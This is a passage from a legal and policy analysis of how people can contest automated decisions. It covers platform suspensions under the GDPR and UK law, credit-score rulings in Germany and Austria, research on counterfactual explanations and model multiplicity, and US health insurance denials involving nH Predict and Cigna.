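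A company could therefore lawfully use software to block a British driver, as long as it meets its other data protection duties and offers her human review afterwards. In the terms used for the refused loan, she has a review but no final say. Her protection depends on whether she knows she can ask for it. PPC Land cites a survey by the Dutch regulator in which almost 40 percent of people in the Netherlands were unaware that they could ask for a human to step in, and there is no obvious reason to expect Britons to know more.

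| Law | Must a person decide before the block? | What if a person decides on the software's advice? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes, unless one of its exceptions applies | Usually outside the article if the involvement is meaningful |
| Platform Work Directive | Yes | The driver can still demand reasons and a review |
| UK GDPR, Articles 22A–22D | No, unless sensitive data are involved | Outside these articles if the involvement is meaningful |

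The EU might also loosen Article 22 itself. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to turn the article from an individual right into a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. According to PPC Land, the proposal expressly allows a company to decide by software alone even when a human could have made the decision. That would make it easier to argue that automation is necessary for a contract, and the Uber case would have looked different under the proposed text, according to PPC Land. In early 2026 a draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped the change. The Council and the European Parliament must agree on a text before the law changes.

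The change would matter less for platform workers than for borrowers, because the directive would still require a person to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a worker. A borrower refused by a bank's software has no similar second law to rely on.

### When a person decides on a machine's advice

The driver whom Uber interviewed was worse off than the others in one respect, because the Court of Appeal rejected this driver's request for information about the software that had raised the suspicion. The court held that the GDPR's right to an explanation of an automated decision applies only if the decision is solely automated, and the interview had given people a larger role in this one. As Metikoš points out, this leaves out cases where a person formally decides but an algorithm plays a crucial supporting role.

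The right to a conversation with a human and the right to an explanation serve different purposes. A conversation may let a driver deny the fraud, but if nobody tells her which rule triggered the fraud alert, she may answer the wrong accusation. Companies also have an awkward incentive to add a real but brief human review, since this would let them avoid both the prohibition on fully automated decisions and the duty to explain them.

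Metikoš argues that the court could have read the law more broadly. The GDPR requires information about the logic of automated decisions "at least" in the cases Article 22 covers, which can be read to extend the requirement to other cases. In 2020 the Austrian data protection authority granted a request for such information even though the decision was not fully automated. Metikoš concedes that the Dutch court's reading is understandable because the text is unclear.

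Other rules have partly closed the gap. The Platform Work Directive requires platforms to give written reasons for a suspension by the day it takes effect, even if software only supported the decision. Article 86 of the AI Act, which also covers decisions that a person signs, should help more once the high-risk rules apply. The EU's highest court has held that a credit score can count as the automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. But a company that uses the software as only one source among several may still fall outside Article 22.

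### The duty to make inquiries

British public law addresses the problem by placing duties on the official who decides. In 1976 the education secretary ordered the council of Tameside, near Manchester, to carry out a school reform that its newly elected majority had abandoned. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled against him. Lord Diplock's test was whether the minister had asked himself the right question and taken reasonable steps to find the information needed to answer it. Lawyers now call the obligation to do both the *Tameside* duty.

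The duty applies whether or not a decision is solely automated, so it covers tools that only support a human decision. An immigration officer might refuse a visa because the Home Office's tool has rated the applicant high-risk. Her signature may be enough to avoid the rules on automated decisions, but the applicant could still argue that she should have read the bank statements or found out what the rating was based on. The Home Office would also owe the court a candid account of how she decided, which would help an applicant who had seen only the refusal.

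However, the courts apply the duty lightly. The public body mostly chooses how far to inquire, and judges intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought its inquiries sufficient. A short but sensible check would probably be enough. An applicant must also bring the case quickly, usually within three months. If she wins, the court will normally order a new decision, which may be another refusal.

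The *Tameside* duty binds only public bodies, so a driver cannot use it against Uber. Contract law has a partial equivalent. In *Braganza v BP Shipping* (2015), BP had concluded that an engineer who disappeared from one of its ships had killed himself, and refused his widow a death benefit. The UK Supreme Court ruled for the widow and held that a company with a discretion under a contract must exercise it rationally and consider the relevant matters. A driver could argue that a company does neither when it accuses her of fraud because of an alert that nobody checked. But British courts have been reluctant to apply this rule to a plain contractual right to terminate, so her case would depend heavily on the terms she accepted when she joined the app.

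## Credit scores in Germany and Austria: what a person needs to contest a decision

A person who is refused a loan often has to deal with two companies, a credit agency that calculated her score and a bank that used it to refuse her. Each can blame the other, whereas Uber's drivers knew which company to challenge because Uber both flagged them and closed their accounts. Two judgments of the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, have made it harder for agencies and banks to blame each other and have given applicants a right to an explanation. But an applicant can receive a good explanation and still be unable to show that the refusal was wrong, and researchers have begun to work out what else she needs.

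### When the score is the decision

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, began after a bank refused someone a loan because of a low score from SCHUFA, Germany's best-known credit agency. The applicant wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. According to IHK Saarland, a German chamber of commerce, the data protection authority of the state of Hesse declined to intervene because it thought SCHUFA had explained enough. The applicant sued the authority in the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether Article 22 of the GDPR applied to a score.

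The CJEU held that a SCHUFA score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to make, carry out or end a contract. It rejected the argument that SCHUFA only supplied a probability and the bank made the decision. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would have no duty to explain its scoring, and the bank could not explain a calculation it had never seen, so companies could escape Article 22 by dividing the work between them.

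The CJEU also confirmed the regulators' view that Article 22 is a prohibition. A&O Shearman's *CJEU rules that a credit score constitutes automated decision making* adds that the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to examine whether a German statute on scoring provided a valid exception.

The judgment left applicants with a problem of proof. Banks keep their lending rules confidential, so a refused applicant can rarely show how strongly the bank drew on the score.

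### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile operator refused a customer, known in court as CK, a contract that would have cost her €10 a month. It relied on an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria that rated her not creditworthy. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming a trade secret, and lost in October 2019. The agency had told CK little more than that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting".

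She still received no better explanation, because the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, thought the agency had done enough. CK went to court again. The judges noticed that the information she had received did not even fit the refusal, since it showed her credit standing as very good. They appointed an expert, who concluded that the agency had to give her at least

- the personal data it had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex,
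- the mathematical formula,
- the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and
- the intervals within which different data received the same value.

The expert also wanted the agency to supply a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's. With that list, she could have checked whether the explanation was true.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) set a different standard. The court held that a credit agency must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of her data it used and how, even if the process is complicated. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The word "actually" matters in this case because the profile the agency sent the applicant differed from the one that had led to her being refused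 the contract, and the agency had to explain why.

The court suggested that it could be enough to tell a person to what extent a change in her data would have led to a different result. Researchers call this a counterfactual explanation.

The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access to information whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that claims a secret must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. This is stricter on companies than *Loomis*, where the Wisconsin justices allowed the use of a secret formula they had not seen. But CK may never see the disputed part herself, and would then have to trust that a judge or official had checked it properly. The CJEU ruled more than five years after she first won in Austria. Few people would go to court for that long over a €10 phone contract,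 so the right depends largely on regulators who enforce it without a lawsuit.

### What national courts have ordered since

German courts at first disagreed about how much these rulings required. In April 2025 one regional court, LG München II (2025), dismissed a claim against a credit agency because it found no automated decision, and it also accepted the agency's trade secret defence. Later that month another, LG Bayreuth (2025), held that a credit agency must explain which data affected a score, how, and with what weight, and that trade secrets did not prevent this. Rijo reports that an Austrian court ordered a credit agency in May 2025 to supply a proper explanation within four weeks.

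The original SCHUFA case returned to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that on 19 November 2025 the court required the regulator to act, because SCHUFA had broken the law by not explaining the factors and weights behind the applicant's score of 85.96 percent.

On 21 October 2026 Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, overturned four judgments against SCHUFA, and the cases must now be heard again in Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). The Dresden court had required SCHUFA, almost automatically, to disclose how it weights its criteria. According to Hubrig's *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* (2026), the Bundesgerichtshof held that people have a right to this more detailed explanation only once a score has harmed them, for instance because they have lost a loan or a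 flat. Austria's highest administrative court, the VwGH (2026), has also held that the possibility of harm is not enough.

Under the German ruling, the court will also presume that a SCHUFA score caused a refusal if the company refused the contract shortly after receiving the score. This is a large concession to consumers, who no longer have to prove what happened inside the company. As in the Uber case, the side that holds the evidence has to produce it.

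Hubrig objects that the ruling reduces a right of self-determination to a tool for limiting damage afterwards. The criticism is fair about the weights, because someone planning to apply for a mortgage would like to know beforehand what will count against her. It applies less to wrong data, because the GDPR gives people access to their own data even if no one has refused them anything. A careful applicant can therefore find another person's debt in her file before she applies.

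The dispute concerned information that SCHUFA had supplied in 2023 about an older scoring method. Since spring 2026 the company has been moving to a new score with twelve criteria, which it describes as more transparent. A new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November 2026. The ruling will still matter because it interprets the GDPR and so applies to other agencies and other scores.

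### What Article 86 adds

The GDPR's right to an explanation covers how software used the applicant's data, whereas Article 86 of the AI Act covers the whole decision. Article 86 requires the organisation that uses the system to explain the decision, so a borrower would send her request to the bank.

If the bank replies that an underwriter made the decision but refuses nearly everyone below a certain score, the applicant could use this answer to show that the bank drew strongly on the score. The applicant could then use the GDPR to demand an explanation of the score from the credit agency. Article 86 of the AI Act applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it will help most when a person has signed the decision. The delay to the AI Act's high-risk rules also affects Article 86.

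Neither law makes a complicated model easier to understand. Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, describe three causes of opacity identified by Jenna Burrell: companies keep their methods secret, most people lack the expertise to understand them, and some models are too complex for anyone to follow. The CJEU's rules on trade secrets and plain language address the first two. Douglas (2025), in *Understanding Right to Explanation and Automated Decision-Making in Europe's GDPR*, points out that the usual methods of explaining very complex models only approximate how the model reached its result, and the approximation may be wrong. He would therefore allow full automation only with models simple enough for people to trace. He concedes that complex models tend to be more accurate, but his demand is reasonable for credit scores if twelve criteria are enough to predict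 missed payments well.

### Five grounds of challenge

How useful an explanation is depends on what the applicant wants to argue. The woman who was refused a €5,000 loan might have any of five complaints, and she would need different information for each.

| Ground | Example | Information she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong data | The missed payment was a namesake's | The data used, and the result with the correct data |
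| Irrelevant or forbidden factor | The model counts her sex against her | The factors used, and the result with that factor changed |
| Missing circumstance | She has signed a contract for a better-paid job | A list of what the model considered, and a way to add to it |
| Unreliable model | Equally accurate models would have approved her | The results of those models, and error rates for similar people |
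| Unlawful rule | Points deducted for part-time work disadvantage women without justification | The rule, its justification, and results for many men and women |

Only the first three complaints can be settled mainly from her own file. To show that the model is unreliable or that the rule is unlawful, she needs information about other models or other applicants, which a regulator or consumer organisation can collect more easily.

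People may also disagree about which factors are irrelevant. Dirutigliano and Baldini mention that owning a dog has been linked to lower creditworthiness. A lender could defend using dog ownership because it predicts missed payments, while an applicant could reply that her dog has nothing to do with whether she pays her debts. She may be right that the factor is unfair, but the lender has no legal duty to drop it merely because it seems odd.

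### "€300 more monthly income would have changed the result"

Suppose the lender's model estimates the chance of default by a simple sum (the figures are invented). It starts at 17 percent and subtracts one percentage point for every €150 of monthly income. It adds three points for a missed payment in the past year and two for part-time work. The applicant earns €2,100 a month, works part-time and has one missed payment on file:

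**17 − 14 + 3 + 2 = 8 percent**

The lender approves applicants at or below 6 percent, so the software refuses her. The software then looks for a small change that would have reversed the result, and the lender writes to her that "€300 more monthly income would have changed the result." This is true, since €300 would have removed two points.

The sentence is short and easy to understand, and it reveals almost nothing about the lender's formula. It also gives her a goal, because she can apply again if she finds a better-paid job. Researchers call this recourse, meaning a way to get a different decision in the future. A better-paid job still doesn't guarantee approval, because the lender may have changed its model by then, and a new job might count against her if the new model gives higher scores to people who have stayed with one employer.

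Suppose the missed payment belonged to someone else with the same name. Her correct result was 5 percent, and the lender should have approved her with the income she already had. The sentence about €300 is still true, because it describes how the model treats the recorded data, whether or not those data are right. An applicant who trusts it may spend a year looking for better-paid work when she only needed to correct her file.

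Two other sentences would have been true. Without the missed payment, her estimate would have been 5 percent, and with a full-time job at the same pay, it would have been 6. The first would have alerted her to the false record, and the second might have led her to ask whether the rule on part-time work discriminates against women. The lender instead chose a sentence that suggested she should earn more. Huang and Grote (2026) warn in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that companies may choose explanations that serve their own interests, which earlier researchers named "explanation hacking". A lender can do this without intending harm, because software that looks for changes an applicant can make will naturally recommend a higher income and leave out facts she can't change, such as her sex or her past.

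### The argument that explanations are not enough

Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) develop this problem into a general argument in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. They begin by distinguishing two ways a refusal can be wrong by the lender's own standards. The first is that the applicant would have repaid. The lender wants to lend to people who repay, but nobody can observe whether the applicant would have repaid a loan she never received.

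The second way is easier to prove. Write *p*(*x*) for the real chance of default among people whose true data are *x*. The lender has decided to accept a risk of up to 6 percent, so it should approve her if *p*(*x*) ≤ 6 percent. In practice it has only recorded data, which may contain errors, and a model, which gives only an estimate. The refusal is wrong if her real risk is within the limit but the estimate is above it. The argument then runs roughly as follows:

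1. A lender that accepts a certain level of risk should reverse a refusal if good evidence shows that the applicant was within it.
2. Standard explanations describe how the model treats this applicant and people similar to her.
3. If an explanation conflicts with a sound intuition, for instance that nearly identical people should get the same result, the model must be wrong about somebody in that group.
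4. Nearly every model is wrong about somebody, and the person it is wrong about may not be the applicant.
5. So an explanation of this kind cannot by itself justify reversing her refusal.
6. Evidence of conflicting models, wrong data or missing facts can justify it, so people who have a right to contest a decision need access to that evidence.

The fourth step is the least obvious, and the paper supports it with an example. A lender wants to approve everyone with at least a 50 percent chance of repaying. Because its model is faulty, it refuses a man whose real chance is 20 percent and approves a very similar man whose real chance is just over 25 percent. The first man could complain that someone so similar got a loan. He would have found a real error, but the error was approving the second man, and his own refusal was correct.

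Freiesleben and colleagues also trained a model on a well-known set of 1,000 German credit records. It refused one applicant who asked for 1,344 but would have approved the same person for 1,382, although most people would expect a larger loan to be harder to get. Again, this shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but not where.

The example is a little unfair to real lenders, because the researchers deliberately let the model grow too complex. It was correct for about 68 percent of people in the test, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70 percent, since 700 of the 1,000 borrowers were good risks. An applicant who found that a real bank's model was similarly inaccurate would have good reason to doubt the whole model, even if she could not prove that her own refusal was wrong.

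The argument also applies to two other common methods, LIME and Anchors. LIME estimates which facts pushed a result up or down, and Anchors looks for facts that were enough to produce it. Both describe the model's behaviour near the applicant's case, so they have the same limit as counterfactuals.

### Ten models and one applicant

The paper's most unusual kind of evidence is predictive multiplicity, which means that several models with the same overall accuracy disagree about the same person. This can happen because analysts make many choices when they train a model, and some of them are arbitrary, such as the random number that starts the process.

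Suppose the lender trains ten models that differ only in choices of this kind, and all ten are equally accurate in tests. Four estimate the applicant's risk at 6 percent or less, so the lender would approve her if it used any of them. It would refuse her with any of the other six, and it happens to use one of those.

At most one of the two decisions is correct. If approval is correct, six of the ten models are wrong about her. If refusal is correct, four are. So whatever the truth is, a model picked at random from the ten has at least a 4 in 10 chance of being wrong about her. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this in general. The chance of a wrong decision is at least as large as the smaller of the two shares:

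**chance of error ≥ min(share that approve, share that refuse) = min(4/10, 6/10) = 40 percent**

For an applicant whom all ten models refuse, the smaller share is zero, and multiplicity gives her no argument.

The 40 percent describes the lender's method of picking a model, before anyone knows which model it picked. It is not the chance that this particular refusal was wrong. If the applicant really is a bad risk, the six models that refuse her are right, but the figure is still 40 percent. The proof also assumes that her data are accurate. If all ten models use her namesake's missed payment, they may all agree and still be wrong.

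The lender could respond by averaging the ten models. That would often make the result less arbitrary, but the averaged model might still refuse her. Multiplicity is therefore a strong reason for someone to review her case, but a weaker reason to give her the loan. It also affects equality before the law, because two lenders with the same rules and data could treat her differently only because their models started from different random numbers.

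### Four things an applicant would need

Freiesleben and colleagues conclude that people need four things to contest a decision. The first is to be told how much equally good models disagree about them. The lender should pick these models at random, without looking at the applicant's data, so that it can't choose ones that happen to agree.

Applicants should also be able to see the data the lender used. If an applicant proves that a missed payment in that data was not hers, and the model would have approved her without it, the lender could defend the refusal only by doubting the model it relies on.

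People need to be able to query the model a limited number of times to find out whether a correction would change the result. An applicant could test what would happen without the missed payment or with a full-time job, instead of relying on the one counterfactual the lender picked.

Finally, they should be able to add facts the model did not consider, such as the contract for a better-paid job. The paper proves that extra information can never increase the average number of wrong decisions, as long as whoever uses it gives it exactly the right weight. That condition is hard to meet. The American bail judges had more information than the algorithm, and most of them made worse decisions. A court or lender that lets applicants add facts would therefore do well to check whether its reviewers improve on the model when they use them.

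According to the paper, the GDPR arguably gives people rights to all four already. The claim is much stronger for some than for others. The right to see one's data is explicit. The right to "express his or her point of view" covers adding a fact, but doesn't specify how seriously the lender must take it. A right to question the model is harder to find, because the CJEU accepted that a company could explain a decision by describing what would have changed the result, but did not let the applicant choose the question. The case for disclosing multiplicity rests mainly on a passage in the GDPR's preamble about minimising the risk of errors, and no court ruling described here has required such disclosure.

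The paper also claims that standard explanations alone should not count as an adequate effort to comply with the GDPR. The CJEU's suggestion about counterfactuals weighs against this claim. A company that sends the sentence about €300 may well have met its duty to explain, even if the applicant still has no way to show that the company made a mistake.

### How much evidence should trigger a review

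Whether a counterfactual is useful depends partly on what a person has to prove with it. Huang and Grote distinguish between enough evidence to start a review and enough to overturn a decision. They use the lower threshold, so a person can contest a decision if she can show a serious possibility of error.

By this standard, some counterfactuals are very useful. If a rejected job applicant learns that the model would have selected him for an interview had he been white, he has good grounds to demand a review. He does not have to show that race was the main reason, or that no smaller change would have got him an interview.

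Other errors are harder to find this way. In one of Huang and Grote's examples, a hospital's model predicts that a vegan man is at high risk of chronic fatigue, because vegans often get too little iron. But he has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan, you would not be at high risk" could help him challenge the prediction only if he knows how diet, iron and his illness are connected. In another example, a bank refuses a woman a mortgage because it has recorded her debts wrongly. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake only if it happened to mention her debts. They sensibly recommend that the bank ask her to confirm her data.

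Checking a decision for discrimination can also take many questions. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. To rule this out, someone has to test changes to combinations of traits as well as to each trait alone. With *n* such traits, there are 2ⁿ − 1 possible sets of traits to change, which is 7 for three traits and 31 for five.

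Huang and Grote therefore also propose letting people query the model with a limited number of their own questions. Most people would not know what to ask, so Huang and Grote suggest that case workers with legal and statistical knowledge help them, as a doctor helps a patient work out which habits might explain a headache.

The two papers reach different conclusions, but they can be combined. A strange counterfactual or disagreement among equally good models can start a review, and proof that the data were wrong or that a decisive fact was missing can then overturn the refusal. The threshold for starting a review is lower, but it still needs some limit, because nearly every model gives somebody an odd result and a person who asks enough questions will probably find one. Huang and Grote require the pattern to be robust enough to suggest a real problem. A reviewer could test this by changing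 other details of the file slightly and checking whether the odd result remains, but only if the lender had kept the model it used at the time.

### Gaming, secrecy and cost

People who know how a model works may change their behaviour to suit it without becoming better borrowers. Huang and Grote note that well-off people are usually better placed to do this, so openness could increase inequality. But the risk comes mainly from telling applicants about things they can change, and lenders already do this when they advise people how to succeed next time. An applicant contesting a refusal usually asks about her sex, her age or a payment she supposedly missed. She can have a false record corrected, but she can't easily manipulate any of these.

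Secrecy is a more serious problem for the proposal to let people question the model. If a score adds up twelve factors, each with a fixed weight, thirteen well-chosen questions are enough to work out the whole formula. Questions can also expose information about the people whose records were used to train the model. A lender can reduce both risks by limiting the number of questions and answering only "approved" or "refused" instead of an exact percentage. These limits also make it harder for honest applicants to find mistakes, so perhaps they should get more questions about a mortgage than about a phone contract. A regulator with full access to the model could run the tests that applicants can't, much as the CJEU has courts and authorities examine trade secrets.

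The four kinds of evidence differ greatly in cost. Showing an applicant her data is cheap because the lender already has them. Training ten models is expensive if each must meet the same legal standards as the one in use, but the lender can spread the cost over all its applicants. An error in SCHUFA's score can affect a person's dealings with every bank, landlord and phone company that uses it, while a loan officer's mistake affects her own customers. This is a reason to require more evidence for the score, although critics are right that nobody demands this much of a human loan officer, who may not know why she distrusted someone.

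Each review of new facts costs the lender money. Suppose a reviewer spends half an hour on a case and her time costs €40 an hour, so each review costs €20. She finds that an applicant's true risk is 5 percent, not 8. With the figures used earlier for this lender, a loan at 5 percent risk earns it an average of 0.95 × €300 − 0.05 × €4,700 = €50. The reviews cover their cost only if at least two in five lead to a correction like this, which is unlikely. But this calculation leaves out the loan's value to the applicant. A lender that considers only its own profit will therefore offer fewer reviews than its customers need, which is a good reason for the law to require them.

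## Health insurance denials in the United States: who appeals and who wins

An insurer may give a patient recovering in a nursing home only two days' notice before it stops paying, so she often can't wait a few weeks for an answer to her appeal, as a borrower contesting a refused loan usually can. Americans with private health insurance have extensive rights of appeal, and in the largest dataset, most of those who appeal win. But patients challenge only about one denial in nine, so these rights may do little for those who don't appeal.

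### Prior authorisation and predicted stays

Under prior authorisation, an insurer must approve a treatment before it agrees to pay. The doctor's office sends a request with the patient's records, and the insurer approves all, part or none of it. The best figures come from Medicare Advantage, in which private insurers provide the benefits of Medicare, the federal health programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. KFF, an American health policy organisation, reports in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) that 99 percent of members need approval for some services, typically expensive ones such as hospital stays and chemotherapy. Traditional Medicare, which the government runs, requires approval for far fewer services. Prior authorisation can prevent waste, and traditional Medicare saved about $650 million over four years when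 it began to require approval for routine ambulance trips.

For care after a hospital stay, the insurer also has to decide how long to pay. Software can estimate this by finding earlier patients with similar illnesses and abilities and calculating how long they stayed in care. Suppose similar patients stayed 17 days on average, but a quarter needed more than 24 (these figures are invented). A prediction of 17 days would help a family prepare for the patient's return home. If the insurer used it as a limit, a quarter of such patients would lose their cover more than a week too early. The records also show when earlier patients left, which isn't always when they had recovered. Some may have gone home because their insurer stopped paying.

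### Gene Lokken and nH Predict

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare, part of the largest Medicare Advantage company, paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation and then stopped. His family paid for nearly a year of further care until he died, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands* by Wendell Potter (2026), a former insurance executive who now criticises the industry.

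In November 2023 the estates of Lokken and another patient sued UnitedHealth, alleging that it used a program called nH Predict in place of doctors to decide when to stop paying. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth supplies the program, which compares each patient with a database of about six million others. The plaintiffs say that employees had to follow its predictions or risk being fired. Potter cites internal documents, first reported by the news site STAT, that set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted number of days. On a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is about five hours. If the target applied only to averages, an employee could let one patient stay longer, but would have to shorten other patients' stays to compensate.

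UnitedHealth denies that the nH Predict program decides anything. According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), about 2,000 care coordinators, who are nurses, physiotherapists and similar professionals, use the program to plan each patient's discharge and to help choose when to next review whether the patient still needs care. The coordinators may approve care but not deny it. They refer doubtful cases to about 122 medical directors, all doctors, who apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the program.

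Both accounts could be partly true, because the software could affect who loses cover even if a doctor makes every decision. If the program predicts 17 days, a coordinator may schedule a review for day 17 and then refer the case to a doctor. A similar patient with a longer prediction would be reviewed later.

Denials became more common after naviHealth began this work for UnitedHealthcare in July 2019. UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for requests for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022, according to the U.S. Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), as reported in Becker's Hospital Review's *Medicare Advantage plans ‘intentionally using prior authorization to boost profits’*. The company said that the Senate report mischaracterised its clinical practices and ignored federal criteria that demand closer scrutiny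 of such care. The increase is suspicious, but it can't be attributed to nH Predict, because UnitedHealthcare was automating several parts of the process at the time.

### The promise that a doctor would decide

UnitedHealth asked the court to dismiss the case, partly because no plaintiff had finished Medicare's four levels of appeal: review by an independent organisation, a second review by the same organisation, review by an administrative law judge, and review by the Medicare Appeals Council. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim let the plaintiffs sue anyway. At this stage he had to assume that their allegations were true. They alleged that the insurer sent a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal and paid the few claims that reached the last stages, so nobody got the final decision needed to go to court.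 If so, finishing the process was practically impossible, and some patients had suffered or died in the meantime.

He nevertheless dismissed five of the seven claims, because federal law on Medicare Advantage displaces state law on the same subject, and federal rules already govern what the court would have had to decide in ruling on whether it was reasonable to use nH Predict. The other two claims, for breach of contract and of the duty of good faith that a contract implies, survived because the insurer's documents told members that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" about their care.

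The lawsuit therefore enforces a human final decision only because the company had promised one. The plaintiffs would have had a much weaker case if the documents had not specified who decides. Because the question is narrow, the court may also never examine whether the predictions were accurate.

### What UnitedHealth must disclose

UnitedHealth wanted to begin with documents on whether nH Predict had replaced doctors in the plaintiffs' care at nursing facilities, and to release more only if the case continued. Becker's Payer Issues' *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* reports that the court refused in September 2025. In March 2026, U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) specified what the company had to hand over:

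- documents on how nH Predict works, what the company hoped to gain from it and whether it was meant to supplant doctors' decisions,
- policies for nursing facilities since January 2017, so that the plaintiffs can compare practice before and after the program arrived,
- records of how the company evaluated, paid and disciplined the employees who recommend care, and
- its internal AI review board's documents on the program.

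The company may withhold the program's source code, data, rules and underlying medical guidelines. This makes sense in a dispute about whether employees or the program made the decisions, since pay and discipline records can show whether employees were free to disagree with the program. But without the withheld material, the plaintiffs cannot test the program's accuracy, and a patient would learn little about why it gave her 17 days.

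In August 2026 the parties were arguing about damages. *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) describes one measure of damages as the amount members overpaid for a plan that promised review by professionals. On that theory, the plaintiffs don't have to prove that a particular denial was medically wrong. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to let them represent all affected members, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027, more than five years after Lokken broke his leg.

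### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

Cigna, another large insurer, had doctors sign its denials, but they apparently spent almost no time on them. ProPublica reported in March 2023 that a system called PxDx compared the treatment on each claim with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. When the two did not match, a company doctor could reject the claim in a batch with many others, without opening the patients' files. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

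At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 denials take 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes each. A 1.2-second review clearly fails the test of meaningful involvement that the Uber cases suggest, whatever the doctor's qualifications.

Cigna answered that PxDx was a simple sorting tool, not AI, that it helped pay doctors faster, and that it checked claims only after treatment, so it could not deny anyone care. The last point distinguishes Cigna's denials from Lokken's, although a patient may still get the bill. Cigna's defence is also reasonable for claims where the codes plainly don't match, because a doctor may have nothing to judge. But in those cases the company should call the denial automated and explain the rule behind it, since a doctor's signature suggests a medical judgement that nobody made. Potter reports that Cigna was still fighting a lawsuit over the system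 in September 2026.

### Requests, denials and appeals

KFF counted 52.8 million requests to Medicare Advantage insurers in 2024. The insurers denied 4.1 million of them (7.7 percent) in full or in part. Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, up from 7.5 percent in 2019, and 80.7 percent of these appeals succeeded at least partly. About 380,000 appeals therefore succeeded, while nobody challenged 3.6 million denials.

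Denial rates are a poor way to compare insurers. UnitedHealth denied 12.8 percent of requests for approval and Elevance 4.2 percent, but Elevance required three requests per member and UnitedHealth one, so both issued about 13 denials for every 100 members. An insurer can lower its denial rate by requiring approval for treatments it almost always approves, which adds paperwork without helping patients.

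### How many denials are wrong

The high success rate of appeals does not show that most denials are wrong. The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) against UnitedHealth claims that nH Predict has a "90% error rate", but according to Potter, that figure is the share of challenged denials that were reversed. It would be the program's error rate only if the challenged cases were typical of the rest and the program had really decided them.

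Take 1,000 denials that follow the 2024 averages. Patients appeal against 115, and insurers overturn 93. Assume for now that every overturned denial was wrong and every one upheld was right. Nobody has checked the other 885, so the total depends on what one assumes about them:

| Share of the 885 unchallenged denials that were wrong | Wrong denials in all 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 93 (9.3%) |
| 30 percent | 359 (35.9%) |
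| The same as among the appeals | 809 (80.9%) |
| All | 978 (97.8%) |

If *a* is the share of denials appealed and *r* the share of appeals that succeed, the possible range is

***a* × *r* ≤ share of wrong denials ≤ *a* × *r* + (1 − *a*)**

The width of the range is 1 − *a*, or 88.5 percentage points here. It depends only on the share of denials appealed, so even a success rate of 100 percent would not narrow it. According to the complaint against UnitedHealth, only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. If that were the share of denials appealed, and 90 percent of the appeals succeeded, the true share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.2 to almost 100 percent.

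People with good cases are probably more likely to appeal, especially when their doctor encourages them, which would put the true figure below 80.9 percent. But the sickest patients may have excellent cases and be too weak to pursue them, which would push the figure up. The appeals data can't show which effect is larger.

The assumption about the 115 appeals is also doubtful. KFF points out that a reversal may only mean the first request lacked some paperwork. In that case the insurer's decision was defensible when made, though the patient still had to wait. An insurer that judges appeals against its own decisions may also uphold some bad denials. Appeal success rates ranged from 51.0 percent at Kaiser to 95.5 percent at Centene, and a low rate could mean careful first decisions or a harsh appeals department. Some members of Congress want to penalise insurers whose denials are overturned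 too often, which would give insurers a reason to reject more appeals.

A random audit would remove much of this uncertainty. Suppose independent doctors examined 400 randomly chosen unchallenged denials and found 30 percent wrong. The margin of error would be about 4.5 percentage points, so the share of wrong denials among all 1,000 would lie between roughly 32 and 40 percent, a range of 8 points instead of 88.5.

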